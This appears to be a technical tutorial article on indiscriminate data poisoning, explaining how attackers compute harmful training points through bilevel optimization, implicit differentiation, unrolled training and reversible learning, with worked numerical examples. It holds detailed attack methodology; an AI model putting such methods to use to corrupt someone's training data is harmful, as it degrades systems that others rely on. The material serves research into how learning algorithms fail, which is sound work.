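# Back-gradient and Unrolled Optimization for Indiscriminate Data Poisoning

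## Indiscriminate poisoning as a bilevel optimization problem

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. In an indiscriminate poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts a small part of the training set so that the trained model makes more errors on inputs of every kind. Spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers all train on data that strangers can supply, and operators who scrape the web or retrain on user feedback cannot check every item. Unrolled optimization finds harmful training data by differentiating the model's final error through its training steps, with respect to the individual pixels or features of the corrupted points. Back-gradient optimization does the same while running the training steps in reverse, which saves memory. Researchers mostly use both methods to measure how badly a learning algorithm can fail.

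Indiscriminate poisoning is easy to confuse with targeted and backdoor poisoning. A targeted attack makes the model fail on particular examples chosen in advance. A backdoor attack makes it fail on any input that carries a trigger, such as a small pattern stamped on an image, so the attacker also needs access to the inputs after training (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022, *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*). The 2023 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, lists targeted and backdoor poisoning separately from "availability poisoning", the security term for an attack that makes a service useless to everybody.

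### The threat model

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) introduced the back-gradient attack in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*. They describe an attacker by her goal, knowledge and capability, a scheme they extended from earlier security work. According to the OECD's summary, NIST's current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), still uses these dimensions, along with the type of system and the stage of its life cycle at which the attack happens.

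Muñoz-González and colleagues added a distinction based on which errors the attacker wants. A classifier with two classes can get an input wrong in only one way, but one that sorts images into ten digits can do so in nine. An error-generic attack aims for any wrong answer, while an error-specific attack aims for particular ones, such as 8s classified as 3s. Whether an attack is targeted or indiscriminate depends instead on whose inputs are misclassified, so an attack meant to make the model read every digit as the next one up is both indiscriminate and error-specific. Some authors use "targeted" to mean "error-specific", so the word needs checking in each paper.

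As to knowledge, a perfect-knowledge attacker has the training data, the features that represent each input, the learning algorithm with its loss function, and the trained weights. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, grant her any defence in use as well. They concede that this is unrealistic in most cases, and make the assumption because they want to know how an algorithm fares at worst. (Lu and colleagues reserve "perfect knowledge" for an attacker who also holds the test data, and call one without it "training-only".)

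There are two standard ways to weaken the assumption. An attacker with surrogate data knows the learning algorithm but not the training set, so she collects similar data from similar sources and trains her own copy of the model. An attacker with a surrogate learner has the training set, perhaps because it is public, but doesn't know the algorithm. She makes her poison against some other model and relies on transfer, the effect that poison made against one model has on another. Muñoz-González and colleagues also put in this second group the attacker who knows the algorithm but finds the optimization against it too hard.

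The attacker's capability depends on how much data she controls and what she may do to it. The amount is called the poisoning budget. Lu and colleagues define it as ε, the number of poison points divided by the number of clean ones, and assume that the attacker can only add points, since changing existing ones would mean breaking into the victim's database. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead replace clean points with poison points. The two conventions hardly differ at 3% (3 points added to 100 are 2.9% of the result), but points added at an ε of 50% make up only a third of the final training set.

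The second is the feasible set Φ, the points that the attacker may submit. For greyscale images, Φ is usually a box with every pixel between 0 and 1. It may have to be tighter because attackers do not normally assign the labels, so a poison point meant to be labelled 7 has to look enough like a 7 to whoever labels it. Other choices of Φ describe rather different attackers. In the poisoning example of *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the attacker can alter every training point of a regression model but may only shift the target values, and the budget limits the total shift.

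### Two nested problems

Take a single poison point with features $x$ and a label $y$ that the attacker chooses at the start and then leaves alone. Write $w$ for the model's weights. Let $L_{\text{tr}}(x,w)$ be the training loss, computed on the clean training data together with the poison point, and let $L_{\text{val}}(w)$ be the validation loss, computed on clean data that the attacker has set aside. An error-generic attacker then faces this problem:

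$$\max_{x\in\Phi}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(\hat w(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat w(x)\in\arg\min_{w} L_{\text{tr}}(x,w).$$

The first half is the attacker's search, and the second half is ordinary training. This is a bilevel problem, because the outer optimization depends on the solution of the inner one. Economists call it a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds as well as possible. Lu and colleagues use these terms, with the attacker as leader. When there are many poison points, $x$ stands for all their features together.

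In practice the learner does not get $\hat w$ from a formula. Gradient descent starts from some weights $w_0$ and repeats

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\nabla_w L_{\text{tr}}(x,w_t)$$

with a step size $\eta$. When an attacker computes her gradient through $T$ of these steps, $T$ is the horizon.

An error-specific attacker instead relabels the validation data with the answers she wants the model to give, keeps the true labels wherever she wants normal behaviour, and minimizes the loss on this data. Targeted attacks take a similar form, so the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) writes them as a minimization inside a minimization.

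The attacker wants the model to make errors on clean data, so her objective has to be a loss on clean data rather than the training loss that the learner minimizes. Maximizing the training loss would make the problem a zero-sum game and far easier to handle. But as Lu and colleagues explain, that loss can rise because the poison points themselves are hard to fit, while the model still does well on clean data.

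That choice creates the difficulty on which the rest of the subject turns. The poison point appears nowhere in $L_{\text{val}}(w)$. Differentiate that expression with respect to $x$ at fixed weights and the answer is zero, in every direction. The poison matters only because it changes what the learner ends up with, so the chain rule has to go through the trained weights:

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{val}}=\left(\frac{d\hat w}{dx}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_w L_{\text{val}}(\hat w).$$

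The result is the hypergradient, which some papers call the metagradient. Its first factor, $d\hat w/dx$, measures how each trained weight would change if the attacker slightly changed each feature of the poison and the learner retrained. The second factor is an ordinary gradient, which any machine-learning library can compute. For kernelized support vector machines, the formula has an additional explicit term because their predictions use some of the training points directly.

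### The outer loop

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that bilevel problems of this kind are strongly NP-hard, and generally non-convex even when the inner problem is convex. Attackers therefore use gradient ascent, without expecting to find the best poison. The version by Muñoz-González and colleagues works as follows.

1. Copy a point from the training set and flip its label.
2. Train the model on the clean data plus the poison point.
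3. Compute the hypergradient and move the point a step along it, with a step size $\alpha$ of the attacker's own.
4. If the point has left the feasible set, bring it back, and return to step 2 until the validation loss stops rising by more than a small tolerance.

Steps 3 and 4 together are the update

$$x\leftarrow \Pi_\Phi\big(x+\alpha\,\nabla_x L_{\text{val}}\big),$$

where $\Pi_\Phi$ is the projection onto the feasible set. For a box it simply clips: a pixel that has reached 1.2 goes back to 1.

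With several poison points, Muñoz-González and colleagues optimize one at a time and make repeated passes over the set, so computation grows with the number of points. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues update a whole batch at once. The basic loop has changed little since. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) starts from unaltered training images and estimates the validation loss on a fresh sample of validation data at each step. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) still clones training points, moves them by gradient ascent, projects them back onto the allowed set, and restarts the model's training after every update.

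The damage measured in these attacks is a lower bound on the worst case, because gradient ascent stops at a local maximum. A weak result may therefore mean that the model is robust or just that the search was poor. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe the perfect-knowledge setting as showing upper bounds on the damage, which would be right if the attacker solved the bilevel problem exactly.

### Implicit differentiation

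Before 2017, attackers got $d\hat w/dx$ from a property of finished training. At a minimum of the training loss the gradient vanishes:

$$\nabla_w L_{\text{tr}}\big(x,\hat w(x)\big)=0.$$

This is the stationarity condition, or KKT condition after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. It holds for the old poison point and, once the learner has retrained, for the slightly shifted one too, so its derivative with respect to $x$ must also vanish. Write $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L_{\text{tr}}$ with respect to the weights, and $B$ for the matrix of mixed derivatives, $\partial^2 L_{\text{tr}}/\partial w\,\partial x$, with a row for each weight and a column for each feature. Differentiating gives

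$$B+H\,\frac{d\hat w}{dx}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat w}{dx}=-H^{-1}B,$$

and the hypergradient becomes

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{val}}=-B^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_w L_{\text{val}}(\hat w).$$

Suppose a model has one parameter $w$, fitted by least squares to 99 clean numbers and one poison number $x$, so that $\hat w$ is the mean of all 100. With the loss $\tfrac12(w-a)^2$ for each number $a$, the Hessian is 100, $B$ is −1, and $d\hat w/dx$ is 1/100. If the validation loss is $\tfrac12(w-m)^2$ for some true value $m$, the hypergradient is $(\hat w-m)/100$. Its magnitude grows as the attack moves $\hat w$ away from $m$, so gradient ascent would push $x$ to infinity if the feasible set did not bound it.

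Real classifiers can behave the same way. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) used this approach in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* to attack a classifier that separates two classes with a wide margin. They found that the validation error surface was unbounded for linear models, and they had to stop the search once the poison point strayed too far from the training data. Their derivation is also specific to this classifier, whose solution changes smoothly with the poison only while every training point keeps its role (on the margin, on the wrong side of it, or irrelevant to the solution). They therefore took small fixed steps and updated the exact solution after each one.

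The formula holds only if the learner has reached an exact stationary point, because the equation that the attacker differentiates is false elsewhere. The training loss must also have two continuous derivatives and an invertible Hessian. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, observe that at a minimum, invertibility amounts to local strong convexity, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction. In practice attackers wanted a convex loss, since every stationary point of a convex loss is a global minimum, however training reached it. Muñoz-González and colleagues reported in 2017 that all earlier poisoning attacks of this kind had targeted convex learners. One apparent exception attacked a deep network's features, but it froze all the layers below the last and poisoned only the logistic classifier on top.

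### What the formula costs

With $p$ weights, computing and inverting $H$ takes time of order $p^3$ and memory of order $p^2$. A logistic-regression classifier for ten classes of 28-by-28-pixel images has 7,850 weights, so at four bytes per entry its Hessian takes about a quarter of a gigabyte. The small convolutional network on which Muñoz-González and colleagues tested their attack has more than 450,000 weights, and its Hessian would take about 800 gigabytes.

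Most of that expense is avoidable. The attacker never needs $H^{-1}$ itself, only its product with one vector, so she can solve the linear system

$$H v=\nabla_w L_{\text{val}}(\hat w)$$

for $v$ and then compute $-B^{\top}v$. That is one system, where computing $d\hat w/dx$ in full would take one for every feature of the poison. The conjugate gradient method solves it by successive approximation, and touches $H$ only by multiplying it with a vector in each round.

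Such a Hessian-vector product does not require the matrix. The Hessian records how the gradient changes as the weights move, so it is enough to move the weights a little way along the vector $z$ and compare gradients:

$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla_w L_{\text{tr}}(x,w+hz)-\nabla_w L_{\text{tr}}(x,w)}{h}$$

for a small number $h$, with equality in the limit as $h$ goes to zero. The price is two gradient evaluations and the memory for two gradients. The product with the mixed derivatives works the same way, with the gradient taken with respect to the poison:

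$$B^{\top}z\approx\frac{\nabla_x L_{\text{tr}}(x,w+hz)-\nabla_x L_{\text{tr}}(x,w)}{h}.$$

It takes even less computation, because $x$ occurs only in the poison point's own term of the training loss. The step size $h$ must be small enough that the curvature barely changes over the step, but large enough that rounding error doesn't dominate the difference. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues avoid choosing $h$ by using automatic differentiation on the scalar $z^{\top}\nabla_w L_{\text{tr}}$, whose gradient with respect to $w$ is exactly $Hz$.

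They calculate that the time to compute a hypergradient falls from order $p^3$ to order $(T_{\text{KKT}}+\sqrt{\kappa})\,p$, and that memory becomes linear in $p$, plus the space to store the poison. Here $T_{\text{KKT}}$ is the number of training steps needed to reach a stationary point, and $\kappa$ is the Hessian's condition number, the ratio of its largest curvature to its smallest. If $\kappa$ is 100 times larger, conjugate gradient needs about ten times as many iterations.

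### Why neural networks break the premises

Fast Hessian-vector products do not reduce $T_{\text{KKT}}$, which is the first problem for neural networks. Training to a true stationary point takes a lot of computation, and the outer loop would have to repeat it after every update to the poison, so practitioners stop long before reaching one. The remaining training gradient then introduces substantial error into the outer gradient. If the loss has a curvature of 0.0001 along some direction, the inverse Hessian multiplies any component along that direction, including errors, by 10,000. Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that loose convergence thresholds can spoil the outer gradient even for learners with convex losses.

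The Hessian may also not be invertible. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive signals and block negative ones, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every prediction unchanged. The loss is flat along that path, so at any stationary point the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse. A penalty on the size of the weights removes this flatness, but the problem usually stays badly conditioned, as Liao and colleagues note. ReLU units also have a kink at zero, where second derivatives do not exist.

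When the training loss is not convex, training can end at many different points. The implicit formula describes how one minimum shifts as the poison changes, but a victim who trains from new random weights may reach a different one. The Hessian can also have negative curvature at the point where training stopped, in which case the conjugate gradient method is not guaranteed to converge. Lu and colleagues cite evidence that influence functions, as this formula is known in statistics, are inaccurate for neural networks.

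Researchers have used the formula on neural networks even though its premises fail there. Lu and colleagues built an attack on it, evaluating it at the current weights, well short of a stationary point, and solving the linear system with conjugate gradients. Liao and colleagues replace the Hessian with a layer-by-layer approximation that is easy to invert. They report better results than unrolling on models up to the size of the language model BERT, in tasks that include meta-learning and cleaning noisy training data. Without its premises the method has no guarantee, so whether the approximate gradient still points in a useful direction has to be tested by experiment. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided the need for a stationary point by training the model for $T$ steps, whether or not it had converged, and differentiating through those steps.

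## Computing the gradient by unrolling the training steps

Unrolling begins with a change to the inner problem. The attacker stops asking for the weights that minimize the training loss, and asks instead for the weights $w_T$ that gradient descent reaches after exactly $T$ steps from some starting weights $w_0$:

$$\max_{x\in\Phi}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(w_T(x)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\nabla_w L_{\text{tr}}(x,w_t),\quad t=0,\dots,T-1.$$

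Unrolling replaces the arg min with a fixed sequence of calculations that produces $w_T$. The sequence is like a neural network in which each layer is a whole training step and the poison point feeds into every layer. Backpropagation, the standard way to differentiate a network by working from its last layer to its first, can therefore differentiate through training as well.

Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, applied unrolling to neural networks after others had tried it on small problems. They wanted to tune training settings such as step sizes, and saw that the training data could be treated as another setting. In one demonstration, they started with ten blank images with the fixed labels 0 to 9 and adjusted the pixels so that a model trained on those ten images would do better on 10,000 handwritten digits.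 Muñoz-González and colleagues used the same calculation to increase the validation loss instead of reducing it.

### The backward recursion

The poison point shifts the weights at every training step, and each shift passes through all the later steps before it reaches $w_T$. Following each shift forward separately would repeat most of the computation. Backpropagation avoids this by starting at the last step and reusing what it has already computed.

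Let $a_t$ be the gradient of the final validation loss with respect to the weights at step $t$. At the end of training it is an ordinary gradient, $a_T=\nabla_w L_{\text{val}}(w_T)$. Now go back one step. A small change in $w_t$ carries over into $w_{t+1}$ directly, and it also changes the training gradient that the learner subtracts, by the Hessian times the change. Write $H_t$ for the Hessian of the training loss at $w_t$, and $B_t$ for its mixed derivatives there. The chain rule then gives

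$$a_t=a_{t+1}-\eta H_t\,a_{t+1}.$$

A small change in the poison $x$ also changes the training gradient at step $t$, this time through $B_t$, so the step adds $-\eta B_t^{\top}a_{t+1}$ to the hypergradient. Summing over the steps,

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{val}}(w_T)=-\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}B_t^{\top}a_{t+1}.$$

As a procedure this needs only two running totals, $a$ for the weights and $g$ for the poison:

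1. Train for $T$ steps. Set $a$ to the validation gradient at $w_T$ and $g$ to zero.
2. For $t=T-1$ down to $0$, replace $g$ by $g-\eta B_t^{\top}a$, and then replace $a$ by $a-\eta H_t a$.
3. Return $g$, which is now the hypergradient.

Inside the loop, the attacker must update $g$ before $a$, because the update to $g$ uses the old value of $a$. The second derivatives $H_t$ and $B_t$ must be evaluated at $w_t$, because the step from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$ used the training gradient at $w_t$. The pseudocode of Muñoz-González and colleagues evaluates them one step late, at $w_{t+1}$. This error makes no difference when the second derivatives are constant, and little when the steps are small.

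The recursion also applies to optimizers other than plain gradient descent. Momentum and Adam carry extra quantities from step to step, such as a velocity or running averages of past gradients. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* combines these with the weights into a single state and runs the same recursion on that state.

### What it costs in time

Each backward step needs two products with second-derivative matrices, $H_t a$ computed over the training set (or over the current batch, if the learner uses minibatches) and $B_t^{\top}a$ computed over the poison alone. As with the implicit formula, the attacker doesn't need to form either matrix, and automatic differentiation can compute both products at once.

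*Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) uses the standard textbook estimate that such a product takes three to four times as much computation as the step being differentiated. Computing a hypergradient, including the training itself, therefore takes about four or five times as much computation as training alone. Muñoz-González and colleagues unrolled 60 steps of logistic regression on handwritten digits, so each update of a poison point took roughly as much computation as 240 to 300 training steps. In practice the ratio can be higher for large models, because the specialized software that speeds up ordinary training doesn't yet have an equivalent for a backward pass through a backward pass.

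The total time is of order $T$ and barely depends on the amount of poison, because a single backward pass yields the hypergradient for every feature of every poison point. This let the metagradient attack change 1,000 colour images at once, about three million pixel values. But the backward pass needs all the weights from $w_{T-1}$ back to $w_0$, and for a large network they do not fit in memory.

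### Three steps by hand

Suppose a model fits one weight $w$ to a list of numbers by least squares. Nine tenths of the numbers are 0, and the rest are poison at $x=10$. The gradient of the average training loss is $w-0.1x$, so the Hessian is 1 and $B$ is −0.1 at every step. The validation numbers are all 0, so the validation loss is $\tfrac12 w^2$. Training starts at $w_0=0$ and runs for three steps with step size 0.5.

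In the forward pass, the training gradient at 0 is −1, so the first step takes the weight to 0.5. The next two steps take it to 0.75 and 0.875. Each step halves the remaining distance to the minimum at $\hat w=1$.

The backward pass starts with $a$ equal to the validation gradient, 0.875. Undoing the last step adds $0.5\times0.1\times0.875=0.04375$ to $g$ and then halves $a$ to 0.4375. The middle step adds 0.021875 and the first adds 0.0109375, for a total of 0.0766. The final value of $a$, 0.109, is the gradient with respect to the starting weight, which this attacker doesn't need. Calculating the gradient directly gives the same result. Three steps from zero give $w_3=0.0875x$ for any $x$, so the validation loss is $\tfrac12(0.0875x)^2$, and its slope at $x=10$ is 0.0766.

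The implicit formula gives 0.1 because, at the true minimum, the validation gradient is 1 and $\hat w$ moves by 0.1 for each unit that the poison moves. The unrolled result is lower because, after three steps, the weight and its derivative with respect to $x$ have each covered only 87.5% of the way to their values at the minimum. Each contributes a factor of 0.875, so the result is $0.1\times0.875^2$. After $T$ steps it is $0.1\,(1-0.5^T)^2$.

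| Steps $T$ | Final weight | Unrolled hypergradient | Implicit formula evaluated at $w_T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.0766 | 0.0875 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.0938 | 0.0969 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.0998 | 0.0999 |
| no limit | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last column shows what an attacker gets if she stops training early and applies the implicit formula anyway, as Lu and colleagues did with neural networks. The exact value is 0.0766 if the victim trains for three steps and stops, and 0.1 if the victim trains to convergence, so her answer of 0.0875 at $T=3$ is exact in neither case. In the second case, an attacker who unrolls only three steps underestimates how much the poison matters.

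### When the two gradients agree

The gap in the table closes for a reason that carries over to larger models. Suppose that training happens to start at the minimum $\hat w$. The weights then never move, so $H$ and $B$ are the same at every step and the sum becomes a geometric series:

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{val}}=-B^{\top}\Big[\eta\sum_{j=0}^{T-1}(I-\eta H)^j\Big]\nabla_w L_{\text{val}}(\hat w).$$

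The bracket is the start of the Neumann series for $H^{-1}$, the matrix version of $1+r+r^2+\dots=1/(1-r)$, so the unrolled formula is the implicit formula with the series for the inverse Hessian cut off after $T$ terms. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) sets out this equivalence and credits it to *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2019), which turned it into an approximation that keeps only the final weights and computes every term of the series there. Memory use then stays constant regardless of the number of terms.

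Looking at one direction at a time makes the condition for agreement plain. Along a direction in which the training loss has curvature $\lambda$, the implicit formula multiplies the validation gradient by $1/\lambda$. Unrolling multiplies it by

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda)^T}{\lambda}.$$

The two agree as $T$ grows if $1-\eta\lambda$ lies strictly between −1 and 1 for every curvature $\lambda$ at the minimum. This requires every curvature to be positive (local strong convexity) and the step size $\eta$ to be below 2 divided by the largest curvature. Gradient descent needs the same limit on the step size to converge to that minimum, so the attacker assumes little beyond what the victim's training already satisfies.

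Real training starts away from the minimum, and the second derivatives change along the way. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the unrolled derivative still converges to the implicit one in this setting. Their main theorem assumes that the update is smooth and a contraction, meaning that one training step brings any two sets of weights closer together by at least a fixed factor. If the update contracts only near the minimum, the derivative still converges as long as training reaches that region, but the theorem no longer bounds the error during the early steps.

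Agreement can also come late. In the toy problem the poison shifts the minimum and leaves the curvature alone. In regression, where the poison is a vector of input features, it changes the curvature $h$ as well. With one weight and a quadratic loss, the distance to the minimum after $T$ steps is $(1-\eta h)^T(w_0-\hat w)$. Differentiating with respect to $x$ gives

$$\frac{dw_T}{dx}-\frac{d\hat w}{dx}=-(1-\eta h)^T\frac{d\hat w}{dx}-\eta h'(x)\;T(1-\eta h)^{T-1}(w_0-\hat w).$$

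The left side is the error in the unrolled derivative. The first term on the right shrinks steadily, but the second contains the factor $T(1-\eta h)^{T-1}$, which rises before it falls. With $\eta h=0.01$, this factor grows from 1 to about 37 at step 100 and doesn't return to 1 until about step 645. The weights move steadily toward the minimum throughout.

Scieur, Gidel and colleagues named this effect in *The Curse of Unrolling* (2022) and worked out its size for quadratic losses. They credit the basic convergence result to Gilbert (1992). With the step size that trains fastest, their bound on the derivative's error can rise for about as many steps as the condition number of the Hessian. Under an extra assumption about the starting point, the rise disappears once the step size is below about 1.4 divided by the largest curvature, but training then converges more slowly. They also saw the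 error rise in a ridge regression on medical data. Their result and that of Mehmood and colleagues are both upper bounds, so the effect may not occur on a given problem.

A flat training loss therefore doesn't mean the hypergradient has settled, so an attacker has to watch the hypergradient itself. Muñoz-González and colleagues chose the number of training steps to get stable gradients. In their spam and malware experiments, this took 80 steps for Adaline (a linear classifier trained on squared error), 100 for logistic regression and 200 for a neural network with ten hidden units.

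When its assumptions hold, the implicit formula usually gives the same gradient with less computation. *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation* (2021) compares the two methods on dataset distillation, which condenses a training set into a few synthetic examples. On handwritten digits, unrolling took just over eight hours, four times as long as implicit differentiation, and the resulting images showed no qualitative difference.

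### What remains of the convexity requirement

Muñoz-González and colleagues say their algorithm only requires the learner to update its parameters smoothly. This is true of the calculation, but the implicit formula relied on several assumptions, and unrolling does not affect them all in the same way.

The recursion gives the exact derivative of $w_T$ even if the victim stops training before reaching a stationary point. However, the attacker has to unroll the same training that the victim will run, or accept a biased gradient.

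Unrolling also removes the need for an invertible Hessian, because the attacker never solves a linear system. This makes a practical difference in nearly flat directions. Where the curvature is 0.0001, a thousand unrolled steps of size 0.1 multiply the validation gradient by about 100, whereas the inverse Hessian multiplies it by 10,000. In a perfectly flat direction, where no inverse exists, the multiplier is $\eta T$. Where the curvature is negative, $1-\eta\lambda$ is greater than 1 and its powers grow with every step, which is one way that exact gradients through long training explode.

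Unrolling still requires smoothness, which many neural networks lack. Consider a single ReLU unit with output $\max(0,\,wx+b)$, where $w=1$, $b=-1$, the target is 1, the loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1. With the poison at $x=1.01$, the unit outputs 0.01 and one training step raises $b$ by 0.099. The derivative of the updated $b$ with respect to $x$ is −0.1 there, so an attacker would expect that moving the poison to $x=0.99$ raises $b$ by 0.101 instead. But at 0.99 the unit is off and $b$ does not move. The increase in $b$ therefore shrinks by 0.099, whereas the attacker expected it to grow by 0.002.

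Automatic differentiation raises no error here and uses the slope on whichever side of the switch the run was on. A network with 100 such units, trained for 60 steps on 1,000 examples, has six million of these on-or-off states over the run, and the hypergradient is exact only for changes to the poison too small to flip any of them. The small networks in the spam and malware experiments of Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided the problem because they used the hyperbolic tangent, which is smooth.

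Max pooling has the same flaw. A max-pooling layer keeps the largest value in each small patch of an image, so the training gradient flows only to that value and jumps when another value becomes the largest. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* replaced max pooling with average pooling, among other changes, before computing hypergradients for an image classifier. The resulting poison still lowered the accuracy of a network trained in the standard way by about ten percentage points, so smoothing the attacker's own copy of the model can work, though it makes the poison somewhat less damaging.

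For learners with kinks, *Automatic differentiation of nonsmooth iterative algorithms* (Bolte, Pauwels and Vaiter, 2022) shows that the unrolled derivatives still converge to the right limit, for almost every value of the parameter, if the update is continuous and a contraction. This covers some widely used methods for convex problems, such as gradient steps followed by a projection, but not the ReLU unit above, where the update is discontinuous. The result does not extend to momentum in general, and the paper gives a case in which the weights converge quickly but their derivatives diverge. The 2021 comparison includes a physics example about how packed particles shift when some of them change size. In that example, gradients through an unrolled optimizer failed to converge from many starting positions, while implicit differentiation worked.

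Randomness causes a milder problem. When the learner trains on random minibatches, the poison point directly affects only the steps whose batch contains it, so $g$ changes only at those steps, while $a$ changes at every step. For an exact result, the attacker fixes the order of the batches and every other random choice, then differentiates that one run. A victim who shuffles the data differently would have a somewhat different hypergradient. This difference is limited when the loss is strongly convex. *Derivatives of Stochastic Gradient Descent in parametric optimization* (Iutzeler, Pauwels and Vaiter, 2024) proves that, in this case, the derivatives end up in a small region around the derivative given by implicit differentiation if the step size is constant, and converge to it if the step size shrinks over time.

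Without convexity, the starting weights can matter far more than the batch order. Suppose the training gradient is $w^3-w-0.1x$, where $x$ is the poison, and the validation loss is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$. At $x=0$, the training loss has minima at −1 and 1. A victim who starts from 0.5 converges to 1, where the validation gradient is zero, so the hypergradient is too. A victim who uses the same data and algorithm but starts from −0.5 converges to −1, where the hypergradient is −0.1.

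The attacker wants to raise the average validation loss over all the training runs that the victim might do. The average of the single-run hypergradients points in a direction that increases this loss, as long as the training updates are smooth. Attackers can therefore use a new run for each update of the poison, and the differences between runs average out. Maclaurin and colleagues did this when they tuned step sizes, using a new random seed for the starting weights and minibatches each time so that the step sizes would not overfit to one initialization. The metagradient attack likewise trains a fresh model on reshuffled data for every update of the poison.

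Averaging does not make the attacker's problem convex. It was already nonconvex for learners with convex losses, and several valleys in the training loss make it harder. Suppose the attacker targets only the victim who starts from 0.5 and can choose any $x$ between −5 and 5. The hypergradient at $x=1$ is positive, so gradient ascent from there, using exact hypergradients, pushes the poison up to 5. The weight moves from 1.05 to 1.19 and the validation loss reaches 0.018. At $x=-5$ the right-hand valley no longer exists, the weight ends at −1.19, and the loss is 2.4, more than a hundred times as high.

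## Reversing training instead of storing it

The backward pass uses the training weights in reverse order, from $w_{T-1}$ down to $w_0$. For a small model, the attacker can store them all. Storing the 7,850 weights of a logistic-regression digit classifier at each of 60 steps takes about 2 megabytes. Maclaurin and colleagues considered larger models, with a gigabyte of weights and tens of thousands of updates. Storing the weights for even 10,000 of those updates would take 10 terabytes. They instead used reversible learning, which recomputes each earlier set of weights from the later one just before the backward pass uses it.

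### From image models to hyperparameters

Researchers used unrolling on two other problems before applying it to poisoning. *Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling* (Domke, 2012) covers models that produce an output, such as a cleaned-up photograph, by minimizing a function that scores every candidate output. Training such a model requires differentiating through the minimization. Implicit differentiation was too sensitive to loose tolerances, so Domke unrolled a fixed number of minimization steps instead. He called this back-optimization and derived it for gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and LBFGS, a faster method that estimates curvature from recent gradients.

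On a small task of cleaning up black-and-white images, 15 steps of momentum or LBFGS gave about the same quality as implicit differentiation, and LBFGS used far less computation. With only a few steps, the results were worse. On a harder task with photographs, implicit differentiation was slow, and its training loss sometimes went up when Domke made the model larger. He attributed the increases to minimizations that had not converged.

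Domke suggested that the same methods would suit hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as step sizes and penalties. Three years later, Maclaurin and colleagues tuned 800 step sizes of a neural network at once, with separate values for each layer's weights and biases at each of 100 training steps. They also learned ten digit images, in which some of the best pixel values were negative. The feasible set of a poisoning attack would normally exclude such values.

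Muñoz-González and colleagues credit both papers with the idea of reversing the training steps, but it comes from Maclaurin and colleagues. Domke's algorithms use the states saved during the forward pass instead of reversing the steps. His minimizations ran for at most 15 steps, so he could store every state, and he mentioned recomputing them from a few stored ones as a fallback.

### Why momentum can be undone

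Gradient descent with momentum keeps a velocity $v$ alongside the weights. At each step the velocity decays by a factor $\gamma$, picks up a little of the new gradient, and then moves the weights:

$$v_{t+1}=\gamma v_t-(1-\gamma)\nabla_w L_{\text{tr}}(x,w_t),\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta v_{t+1}.$$

Someone who has $w_{t+1}$ and $v_{t+1}$ can go back one step by doing the same things in the opposite order:

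$$w_t=w_{t+1}-\eta v_{t+1},\qquad v_t=\frac{v_{t+1}+(1-\gamma)\nabla_w L_{\text{tr}}(x,w_t)}{\gamma}.$$

The first formula computes the old weights from quantities that are already known, so the second formula can evaluate the gradient exactly where the forward pass did. The loss does not have to be convex or even smooth, because both passes evaluate the same function at the same point.

(The order of the two updates matters. In the forward listing that Maclaurin and colleagues printed, the old velocity $v_t$ moves the weights, and undoing that would require the gradient at weights not yet recovered. Their backward listing undoes the version given here, which is also the one that Domke used.)

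The toy problem of the previous section, where the training gradient is $w-1$, illustrates the reversal. With a decay of 0.5, a step size of 1, and the weight and velocity both starting at 0, three steps take the weight to 0.5, 1 and 1.25, and leave the velocity at 0.25. Reversing the last step subtracts 0.25 from 1.25, which gives a weight of 1. The gradient there is 0, so the previous velocity was 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from 1 gives a weight of 0.5, where the gradient is −0.5, so the velocity before that was (0.5 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.5. One more reverse step returns the weight and velocity to 0.

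The formula for $v_t$ divides by zero when $\gamma=0$, which is plain gradient descent. With momentum, the velocity retains information about all the earlier gradients, and the reversal uses it. Without momentum, only the weights remain at the end of training.

### Why rounding breaks the reversal

Maclaurin and colleagues report that their algorithm "fails utterly" in practice, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and multiplying by $\gamma$ loses some of them. Suppose that velocities are whole numbers, and that the computer multiplies them by 0.9 and rounds down. The ten velocities from 50 to 59 then become only nine values, from 45 to 53, because 50 and 51 both become 45. The original velocity can't be recovered from 45 alone.

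The backward pass also magnifies these errors, because it divides the velocity by 0.9 at every step. Where the gradient hardly varies, an error in the velocity grows nearly 38,000 times over 100 backward steps. Maclaurin and colleagues found that the reversed run ends far from its starting point and usually overflows. Floating-point numbers do not help, because the computer still loses information later, when it adds the gradient.

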